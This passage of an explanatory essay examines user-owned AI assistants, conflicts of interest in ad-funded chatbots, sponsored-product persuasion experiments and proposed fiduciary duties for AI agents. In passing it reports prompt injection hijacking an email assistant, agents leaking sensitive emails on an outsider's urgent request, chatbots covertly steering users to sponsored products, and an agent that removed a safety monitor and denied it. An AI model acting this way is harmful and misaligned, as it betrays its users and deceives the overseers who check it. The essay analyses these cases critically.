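Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, two Cambridge researchers, used "intention economy" in 2024 to mean nearly the opposite, a market in which companies buy and sell predictions of what people intend to do. In Searls's version, Ana tells landlords that she wants to move. In the version that worries Chaudhary and Penn, her assistant works out from her questions that she is likely to move, and its provider sells that prediction to a letting agency before she has made up her mind. Both versions need an assistant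 that understands her plans, but they differ in who controls what it learns.

### Machine-readable privacy terms

The most concrete result of the VRM movement is a standard nicknamed MyTerms, which the engineering association IEEE (2026) published in January after more than eight years of work. Searls chaired the group that wrote it. Under MyTerms, a person's software points a company to one or more standard agreements on a list kept by a neutral, non-business body. The company accepts one or declines. The standard doesn't cover negotiating the wording. If the company accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records.

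Customer Commons, a non-profit that Searls co-founded, will keep the first list of agreements. It wants to do for privacy what Creative Commons did for copyright by giving artists a few ready-made licences to choose from. The most basic agreement requires the company to provide its service without surveillance or unwanted data sharing.

MyTerms covers AI agents as well as websites, so Ana's assistant could present the same terms to every shop it visited. But *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, have no privacy field. MyTerms allows any suitable protocol, so developers could add such a field. Until they do, Ana's terms may get lost when her agent passes a task to another agent.

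Companies are also free to refuse. An article in a draft European law would have required websites to respect machine-readable privacy choices, but the presidency of the EU Council, which represents member governments, removed it from its text in June 2026, citing technical challenges and concerns about the evidence. Searls and a coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics want the article back.

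If a company accepts Ana's terms and then breaks them, she has a signed contract. However, Solove (2026) notes in *Privacy as Contract?* that contract law has rarely helped consumers when companies broke the promises in their privacy notices. It is unclear whether those notices are binding agreements or descriptions of policy. MyTerms would remove that uncertainty, but Ana would still have to discover the breach and decide that it was worth suing over.

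Even if every company signed, MyTerms would govern only what those companies do with Ana's data. She would need something else to control which emails and headlines reach her.

### Attention guardians

The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes such a filter. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls it an "attention guardian", a language model agent that chooses what its user sees and works for her alone. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, develop the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

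1. A filter needs to know what each item is about, what the user wants and how well the two match.
2. Today's recommender systems learn all this from behaviour, by recording what huge numbers of people click, skip and linger over.
3. Only the big platforms have such records, so only they can build good filters of this kind.
4. A language model can find out what an item is about by reading it, and what the user wants by asking her.
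5. A good filter therefore no longer needs the records, and the user could own it.

An earlier proposal, "middleware", is software from an independent company that sits between a platform and its users and ranks posts for them. Lazar and colleagues say that it has made little progress because platforms won't share their behavioural data, citing both competition and privacy law. A filter that reads the posts wouldn't need that data. Unlike a platform's recommender, it also wouldn't automatically improve with each new user, so a small company could compete.

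Another advantage of asking people what they want is that their clicks may not match what they would choose on reflection. Someone who opens every angry post about her council may wish she didn't. A recommender that learns from her clicks will show her more of them, but she can tell a language model to stop.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn enough about a user's preferences by asking. Lazar and colleagues cite one study in which written preference profiles worked about as well as a standard method based on ratings, and another in which models learned such profiles from conversation. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTRL-Rec* that people state only a small part of what they want, so a system has to infer the rest from behaviour. Ana's own history, stored on her computer, might be enough for that. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a filter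 can work without other people's data.

The conclusion also leaves Ana dependent on others in two ways. Training the language model takes vast amounts of data and money, so she would rely on a model developer instead of a platform. And a filter can only rank what it can access. She already has her emails, but a guardian that looks for good posts on Facebook needs access to Facebook.

### Agent advocates

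Kapoor and colleagues extend the idea from filtering to everything an assistant does. Their "agent advocate" would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read several social networks and combine them into one feed without advertising or tracking, so users could leave a network without losing touch with the people on it.

An advocate could also change how people pay for news. Most readers won't spend a minute deciding whether an article is worth ten pence. An advocate could read the article and decide for them. If it decided not to buy, it could provably forget the article, so the publisher would lose nothing. This would give publishers some income from readers who never visit their sites.

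Whitt separates an agent's capabilities from its relationship with the person it represents, and warns that a capable assistant without a duty of loyalty may be a "double agent". Kapoor and colleagues want publicly funded models and computing power, open technical standards and action by competition regulators, to give people an alternative to agents that serve platform companies. They place these platform agents and agent advocates at opposite ends of a continuum, and would be content to get as close to the advocate end as is safe.

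### Cost, security and access

A user-owned filter for Ana's 240 daily emails and headlines avoids the high cost of running language models that critics cite. Carroll and colleagues explain that the cost is too high for a platform, which would have to query the model a billion times to find the best matches for one request among a billion items. For collections larger than Ana's, a search that uses less computation can produce a shortlist for the model to judge.

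CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues propose, is another solution. They use a large model to score many pairs of requests and films, then train a smaller system to imitate the scores. That system turns each film into a list of numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one model call. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, it increased their satisfaction and sense of control. But the platform has to install it, and the final ranking adds two parts:

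score = predicted engagement + w × match with the user's request

If the platform sets w close to zero, users get nearly the same list whatever they type. A user who owned the filter could choose w herself.

Security is a harder problem because no language model is immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in outside content and the AI system treats it as instructions. Lazar gives the example of an attacker who hijacks an email assistant and makes it forward all of the user's private mail. The assistant could ask permission before every action, but then it would save the user little work. Lazar and colleagues call the threat "serious but not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems too relaxed, because even a bad social media feed can't forward a user's private mail to a stranger. But platform agents face the same risk, so it counts more against giving any agent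 wide access than against user control. Kapoor and colleagues concede that platform companies may have an advantage in security.

Platforms can also keep outside agents off their sites, and Lazar expects them to. He suggests starting with open networks such as Mastodon, and names Apple as a company that might build a guardian independent of the big platforms. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking these agents. Bluesky does allow outside access, and its users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users.

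Kapoor and colleagues also admit that a company selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as a platform and might later stop acting in its users' interests. They answer that open models would give users firmer guarantees, and that agents can undermine the network effects that defeated the platforms' earlier rivals. The second point is a reason to think advocates could compete with platforms, but not a reason to think they would stay loyal to users.

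### AgentRecommender

A user can get a different selection from a platform without its cooperation. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, describes a method that uses the related items many sites display, such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". The user writes what she wants in ordinary language, for instance a list with equal numbers of old and new films. When she opens a film's page, the software does the following:

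1. It collects the K related films that the site shows.
2. A language model picks the most promising film whose page the software hasn't opened yet.
3. The software opens that page in the background and adds its K related films to the collection.
4. It repeats the previous two steps until it has opened B pages.
5. The model chooses K films from the whole collection to show the user.

Sato set K to 10 and B to 8, so the model could choose from up to 90 films instead of 10. If the collection is mostly action films and the user wants variety, the model might open the page of a horror film, which probably links to more horror films. The model sees only titles, and Sato removed the release years from them so that it would have to rely on its general knowledge to judge a film's age or genre.

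He tested the method for 100 users from each of three public datasets:

| What the user asked for in a list of ten | Platform's list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% success | 68% success |
| Films from as many genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| Musicians from as many genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five household products under $19.99 and five at or above it | 16% success | 64% success |

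An earlier tool that only reorders the platform's ten items scored the same as the platform, because reordering can't add an old film to a list of new ones. Success improved greatly when the software opened even one extra page. For household products, success levelled off at around 60% however many pages the software opened, probably because the model couldn't estimate prices from names. With 100 users, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

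These tests show that the method can satisfy a quota, but not that anyone would like the results. The platforms were simulations with a recommender Sato built himself, and no live users took part. He didn't measure how closely the chosen films were related to the one the user was looking at, so a list of five random old films and five random new ones would also have passed. Sato argues that items a few links away are likely to be related, and that users could add relevance to their instructions. Both claims are reasonable but untested.

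The method also can't find anything that isn't linked from the pages it opens. If a news site left stories about the council's finances out of all its lists of related stories, Ana's software wouldn't find them. Opening eight extra pages for each one she reads would slow her down and burden the site, although Sato suggests reusing lists saved from her earlier visits. He ran the tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the user would own the instructions but not the model that interprets them.

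### Helping users say what they want

AgentRecommender relies on users knowing what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that users often don't, a problem they call an "articulation gap". People ask for "funny posts" or "informative news" without foreseeing what else fits that description. Lazar and colleagues had acknowledged the related problem that many people would rather scroll than answer questions, but offered no solution beyond careful design.

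Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview helps people describe a feed they would like. They first asked 400 Americans to describe one. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half read written guidance on the same points and wrote a second description. A language model built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds without labels.

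| How participants made their second feed | Preferred the second | No preference | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their own first attempts. Both groups had a second chance to think, so practice alone can't explain the gain. The interview questions were often simple. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Another had asked for sports and got mostly soccer until the interview established that they meant American leagues and the UFC.

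The improvement is modest, and nearly three in ten people preferred the feed they had described without help. Some found the interview feed repetitive. Others had listed so many preferences that few posts met them all, and one Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars. Participants rated the feeds only once, right after making them, so it is unclear whether they would have wanted the same thing a month later.

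An interview might help with Ana's council, because she would never think to ask for stories about local government finance but might say yes if an interviewer asked whether she wanted to know about threats to local services. But a provider that wrote the interviewer's instructions could influence which subjects she considered, even if she made every decision herself.

### Running an assistant at home

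The surest way to stop a provider from changing an assistant is for users to run it themselves. This requires an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues thought it would be infeasible "for some time" to run an agent advocate on a user's device, but Lazar and colleagues thought that same year that personal devices might run the best models of 2025 within two years.

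Size is now a bigger obstacle than quality, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If each weight takes half a byte, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, and therefore a server. The strongest open models tend to be closer to a trillion weights.

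Filtering may not need the strongest models. Sato ran GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, and Popowski and colleagues expect a smaller model could eventually sort posts for their feeds. A technically confident user can probably already run an assistant at home that sorts email and summarises headlines. Running an agent that books, buys and negotiates across thousands of services is much harder.

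Many people who want control over their assistants will settle for having only some. ProjectVRM describes the set-up of Pete Kaminski, who has worked every day since spring 2026 with a small team of AI assistants. Their memories and files are on his own machine, but their "thinking power" comes from the cloud. He would keep the memories if a provider closed his account, but the provider can still see what he sends to the model and change how it responds. Renting a server to run an open model would prevent the provider from changing the responses, but it would take more work.

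A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, but it keeps whatever leanings its developer trained into it. Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. They expect American platform companies to use licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from the companies. They assume that few people will build their own agents. Most would get an advocate from a small company that uses open models, and would have to trust that company.

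## Conflicts of interest when providers or advertisers pay for the assistant

A small company that sells agent advocates and a large one that gives its chatbot away both need income, which can come from users, advertisers or another part of the business. Unless all of that income comes from users, the provider may gain when Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, reads or buys one thing rather than another.

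### What loyalty means

An assistant is loyal if it acts in its user's interest even when its provider or a third party would benefit if it did otherwise. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) consider a system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and put the user's interests first.

One way to test an assistant's loyalty is to hold Ana's interests fixed and change what the provider earns. A loyal assistant's choices stay the same. This is different from accuracy. Ana's assistant cut her landlord's letter to one true line, leaving out the paragraph on how to contest the rent increase. She would read the same line whether the model misjudged that paragraph as unimportant, which would be a mistake, or left it out because the landlord's agency advertises with the provider, which would be disloyal.

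An assistant can be obedient and helpful without being loyal. If Ana asks for home insurance under £10 a month, an assistant that considers only the insurers paying it commission can still follow her instruction exactly. It may even find her a better policy than she would have found alone. A loyal assistant might disobey slightly by telling her that she already has cover through her bank.

An assistant's loyalty to its user can conflict with other people's interests. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves this by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant should care about others as much as its user does, with a required minimum level of care. They admit that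 this approach, which works for decent users, does little about bad ones.

Their criteria for a loyal assistant start with removing clear conflicts of interest and prominently disclosing any that remain. Users or auditors should also be able to see what the system is optimising, and ideally users could adjust it. They also suggest that the assistant should ideally learn its user's values from "revealed preferences", meaning what she actually chooses. This is more doubtful, because an assistant that learned from clicks its user regrets would serve her badly even without a conflict of interest.

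### A ranking model with a weight for the provider

A simple model shows how a conflict of interest changes an assistant's choices. Suppose the assistant gives each item a score:

score = u + w × p

Here u is the item's value to the user, p is its value to the provider, and w is the weight the assistant gives to the provider's gain. A perfectly loyal assistant has w = 0. Ana asks for an insurance policy, and there are three:

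| Policy | Value to Ana (u) | Value to provider (p) | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0 | **8.0** | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 7.8 | 3 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 10.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 | **14.0** |

The assistant recommends A until w exceeds 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07, then B until w exceeds 3.8 / 7, or about 0.54, and C after that. When w is 0.1, it recommends B, which is only 0.2 points worse for Ana than A, and a friend who checked the recommendation would find a good policy. When w is 1, it recommends C, which is half as good for her as A, and the friend would probably object.

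In general, B beats a better policy A when:

u(A) − u(B) < w × (p(B) − p(A))

A small weight therefore changes only choices between nearly equal options, where the change is hardest to notice. It also limits the loss on each choice. If p runs from 0 to 10 and w is 0.1, Ana can lose at most one point at a time. But if she loses 0.2 points on each of ten choices a day, none of the recommendations will look wrong and she will still lose 730 points a year.

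An item can also have negative value to the provider. A report about a data breach at the provider might be worth 8 to Ana and −5 to the provider. With w at 0.1, it scores 7.5, so a story worth 7.6 to her and 0 to the provider would replace it in a briefing, even though nobody paid to have the report left out.

Real assistants need not contain an explicit w, but a provider that trains an assistant on whether people click, buy or come back may build in a similar weight without anyone deciding to. The model also assumes that somebody can measure u, which is often the main difficulty.

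### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it shows ads only to adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are labeled and visually separate from answers, and that advertisers never see anyone's chats. It does not allow ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

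ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly, reaching an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and ads in 89 countries.

The separation between ads and answers is partly technical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to propose candidates. The user still gets a reply if the advertising system fails.

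Advertisers then compete for the space below the answer. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users. In a second-price auction, the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. In many such auctions, relevance multiplies the bid, so a $3 bid for an ad twice as relevant beats a $5 bid. The ad space therefore openly combines the user's interests with advertisers' money, much as the ranking model does, while OpenAI says that money has no weight in the answer above it. In February, OpenAI had said it would show the most relevant advertiser first.

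If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers cannot pay for text in ChatGPT's answers. But even with a separate ad system, the company still has an interest in conversations that lead to purchases. It could train ChatGPT to mention more products, or to end answers with questions about shopping, without involving any advertiser. There is no public evidence that it does, but the incentive is growing because most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes such as purchases. Reece (2026), a blogger, argues that a company making money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them.

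The boundary between advertising and other content may also blur gradually. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* promises "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces visual ads that appear while users wait for an image. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the coloured background of Google's ads faded to white and their label shrank to a small "Ad".

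So far, OpenAI has kept ads away from users of its most powerful filters, Dots, by offering them only on plans without ads. Meta's Muse is free for most uses, and Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so limiting the conflict of interest depends heavily on Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems.

### Assistants that favour their owner's products

A provider can have a conflict of interest even if nobody pays it for placement, because it may favour its own products over competitors', a practice called self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and demoting competing services. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Determined shoppers could still find those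 competitors by turning to later pages, but an assistant that names only three products gives them no further results to look through.

Google now writes answers as well as ranking links, and it has shown ads with its AI Overviews since 2024. It also owns services that compete for a place in those answers, such as YouTube and its shopping and travel tools. Google's interest is much the same as in 2017, but users see fewer alternatives.

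*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes "Buy for Me", an Amazon agent introduced in April 2025 that buys from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon folded it into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. The agent widens customers' choice, but it also lets Amazon collect data on purchases from its competitors and gives it an opportunity to steer customers towards its advertisers. The company doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The paper shows that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity to bias the agent's recommendations, but not that the recommendations are biased.

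A platform may also be able to influence an assistant it doesn't own. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites work by Allouah and colleagues showing that shopping agents respond differently to a "sponsored" label and to a platform's endorsement. If endorsements make agents more likely to choose a product, a platform could favour its own goods by endorsing them, even when the agent acts only for the buyer.

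### Experiments with sponsored products

The best evidence on whether people notice steering comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book to receive afterwards from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

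| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

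The accuracy column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were given a zero, and most scores were zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did could usually identify the books it had promoted.

What the chatbot wrote had a large effect, while position alone had little. All five models followed the instruction to persuade, with no significant differences between them. When the chatbot hid its aim, the share of people it persuaded was 20 percentage points lower, but it still led about twice as many people to a sponsored book as would be expected by chance.

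Labels barely helped, as the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, even though participants had also read a warning beforehand. Aguirre and colleagues had predicted something similar, arguing that companies will bury disclosures in terms nobody reads or, if the law forbids that, repeat them until people ignore them, as with European privacy notices. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to. When an agent chooses for them, people may never see the options it rejected.

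The experiment provides less evidence about harm, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the rest. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had used a persuasive chatbot wanted to keep theirs. Readers also often find several novels about equally appealing, so a small push can change their choice without leaving them much worse off. In real markets, the highest bidder may be the seller with the largest profit margin, and Ana could lose far more on a loan than on a thriller.

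Users can sometimes undo the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Asking for a comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the effect in all twelve. A table makes it harder to promote one product through selective praise. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. Ana would also have to suspect a problem before asking, and she can't ask for a table of emails she doesn't know exist.

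An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If it asks Ana about brand and style but never about price, her answers will lead her to an expensive product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this in simulations with invented preferences, so it offers no evidence about human shoppers.

### An owner's political preferences

The clearest political cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without permission, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about, when users asked about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI blamed another unauthorised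 change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

Two months later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If so, the owner's opinions influenced the answers even though no one had told the model to use them.

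Some of the changes to Grok's answers were deliberate. In July 2025 Musk apologised for a Grok answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's regular themes. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that xAI's updates had by then moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. A user who wanted a neutral assistant got one whose answers changed because its owner disliked them, although Musk says he is correcting a left-wing bias, and a company may reasonably fix answers it considers wrong.

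People caught these cases because the changes were crude or Grok's searches were visible. It would be much harder to find a slant that a provider introduced through training and that affected only choices between nearly equal options.

### What providers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages (standing instructions to a model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In the ranking model, this is a promise to keep w at zero.

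In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first, but the Spec ranks the intentions of several parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The model should approach questions objectively by default, but users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. If a letting agency builds a housing assistant on OpenAI's model, the agency is the developer, and Ana may not know what it has asked the model to do.

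In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the company's "red-line" commitments unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same. He also quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and telling the model not to treat a decision it predicts a user will make as one the user has already made. An assistant that drops the story about Ana's nearly bankrupt council because she probably wouldn't open it comes close to treating its prediction as her decision.

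These rules have gaps. The Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so it doesn't apply to the ad system. The promise about system messages doesn't mention training, and the word "intentionally" excludes a bias that arose from optimising for clicks. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

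Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar ranking. It lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their customers, but not turn Claude against those customers. In February 2026 Anthropic also promised to keep Claude free of ads, but left open the possibility of reconsidering.

### Reputation, subscriptions and competition

Aguirre and colleagues thought that an assistant's loyalty to its users could also benefit its provider. People who trust an assistant tell it more, which makes it more useful and gives its provider an advantage over rivals. A provider caught cheating its users would lose that trust, so concern for its reputation should keep it honest.

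This works well against blatant disloyalty, as when xAI reversed its worst changes to Grok within days of users noticing them. But it works badly against a small w, because users have to notice something first. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

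Subscriptions are a stronger protection against advertisers' influence. A company that earns $20 a month from Ana has more to lose from annoying her than it could make from showing her a few ads. But subscriptions don't remove a provider's interest in promoting its other products or its owner's politics. Grok 4 was available only to paying customers when it began looking up Musk's opinions. And if only paid assistants are loyal to their users, people who can't afford one will get the assistants with the strongest conflicts of interest.

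Competition could push providers to offer loyal assistants if buyers could tell which ones were loyal. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the market for used cars, that when buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good products struggle to charge more for them and may leave the market. A provider that gives up advertising income to keep its assistant loyal has the same problem unless someone can verify that loyalty. A promise to show no ads helps because users can see whether ads appear, but they can't see how the assistant weights the options it ranks. Ana could find some differences by asking two assistants the same question, but she wouldn't find a bias they shared. Even if she did find a bias, she would have the most trouble leaving the assistant that had learned the most about her.

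Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the companies that build and run consumer agents to owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare.

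## Legal duties of loyalty for companies that filter information

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to be loyal to the people they serve. Since 2014, some legal scholars have argued that companies holding people's data should have similar duties as "information fiduciaries". AI assistants have revived the idea, and in July 2026 a US senator introduced a bill that would impose such duties on some of them.

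### What a fiduciary owes

Suppose Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, hires a human secretary to read her post. His duty of loyalty forbids him to take the landlord's money for leaving out the paragraph on contesting the rent. His duty of care requires him to read the letter properly, and his duty of confidentiality forbids him to tell the landlord how much she has saved. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, takes a longer list of duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, including duties to tell the client important facts and to follow her lawful instructions.

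The duty of loyalty is unusually strict. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information breaches it even if the client loses nothing. A disloyal agent may also have to hand over the profits. These rules would help Ana, who could hardly prove what harm a missing paragraph had done her.

### Balkin's argument

Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties over information because of a relationship with the person it came from. His argument, which he developed partly with the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, runs roughly as follows:

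1. People depend on online services and can hardly manage without them.
2. The companies have expertise that their users lack, including knowledge of what they can infer from the data and how they could use it against someone.
3. The companies can watch their users closely, but users can't watch the companies.
4. The companies invite trust, and users give it because they need the service and can't check it.
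5. The law imposes special duties on doctors and lawyers because their clients are in much the same position.
6. It should therefore impose similar duties on these companies.

Balkin and Zittrain observe that many users simply "shrug their shoulders and decide to trust them". The duties would make that trust more reasonable.

The first four premises are plausible for a search engine or a social network, but they may not be enough to support the conclusion. Ana also depends on her electricity company, knows less than it does about power grids and can't easily check her meter, but nobody thinks the company must put her interests before its own. A lawyer differs because he makes decisions on his client's behalf.

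### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), argues on legal grounds that if a social network makes its money by using people's data to sell advertising, its directors can't fully serve both shareholders and users. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders. A strong duty to users would undercut that duty, while one weak enough to avoid this would hardly be fiduciary.

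They also argue that the proposal would solve "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, according to LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, a reply to their article. A loyal social network could still dominate its market and depend on surveillance. They fear that lawmakers who adopted the fiduciary model would become complacent and give up on stronger regulation.

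A good answer to the shareholder objection is that directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statute protecting users would limit what they can do for shareholders, just as pollution laws do. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. This resolves the legal contradiction, but the company would still gain from any disloyalty it could hide.

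The objection about market power is harder to answer because a duty of loyalty doesn't create competitors. But lawmakers can combine that duty with rules that promote competition, as the Senate bill does.

The proposal led to several bills but little law. Another essay from the LPE Project noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop case by case. It suggested that Balkin's idea was more useful as a model for legislation.

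### What changes with an assistant

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks thinks the proposal failed because platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, real delegation by the client and vulnerability that comes from trust. He argues that platforms lack all three, but companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents. Cheong and colleagues likewise note that a platform serves many users with conflicting interests, who seldom give it tasks. By contrast, Ana gives her assistant tasks every day, and it decides how to do them.

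Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet fiduciary standards. Agency law assumes one client and one agent, but several companies may shape an assistant's behaviour. One might train the model, another run it and a third write its instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on both the developer of the model and the company that offers the agent to users. Marks would put it on the company that offers the agent. Neither approach fully settles who pays when each company blames the other.

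An assistant can also harm its user without benefiting its provider. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data, such as medical records and bank details, because someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. They treat this as a failure of loyalty, but it fits better under the duties of care and confidentiality, since the provider had no conflict of interest and a ban on self-dealing would not have prevented the disclosure.

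Their doubts are a stronger argument against treating software as a fiduciary than against holding companies responsible for it. Still, no company can guarantee that such a trick will never work on its agent, so a workable law has to define how hard the company must try to prevent it.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, argue that Congress or regulators must create the duty. Software can't owe it, because the law treats software as a tool of the person using it and software has no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose it on the companies under agency law, which requires the client to have direct control over what the agent does. Their proposal has four parts:

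- **Disclosure:** Companies must reveal commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- **No harmful steering:** They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests.
- **Limits on data:** They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
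- **Consent for risky actions:** In sensitive areas such as finance, the agent must get the user's approval before certain actions.

The rule on steering is weaker than the traditional duty of loyalty. In the earlier insurance example, the assistant recommended a policy only slightly worse for Ana than the best one. A court might not consider that difference material, even if the assistant did this ten times a day. The company would still have to disclose the commission, but in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels did little to reduce steering.

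The proposal is also narrow. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. The proposal follows a 1974 employee benefits law that makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Congress would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so an assistant that manages Ana's savings would be covered before one that writes her morning briefing.

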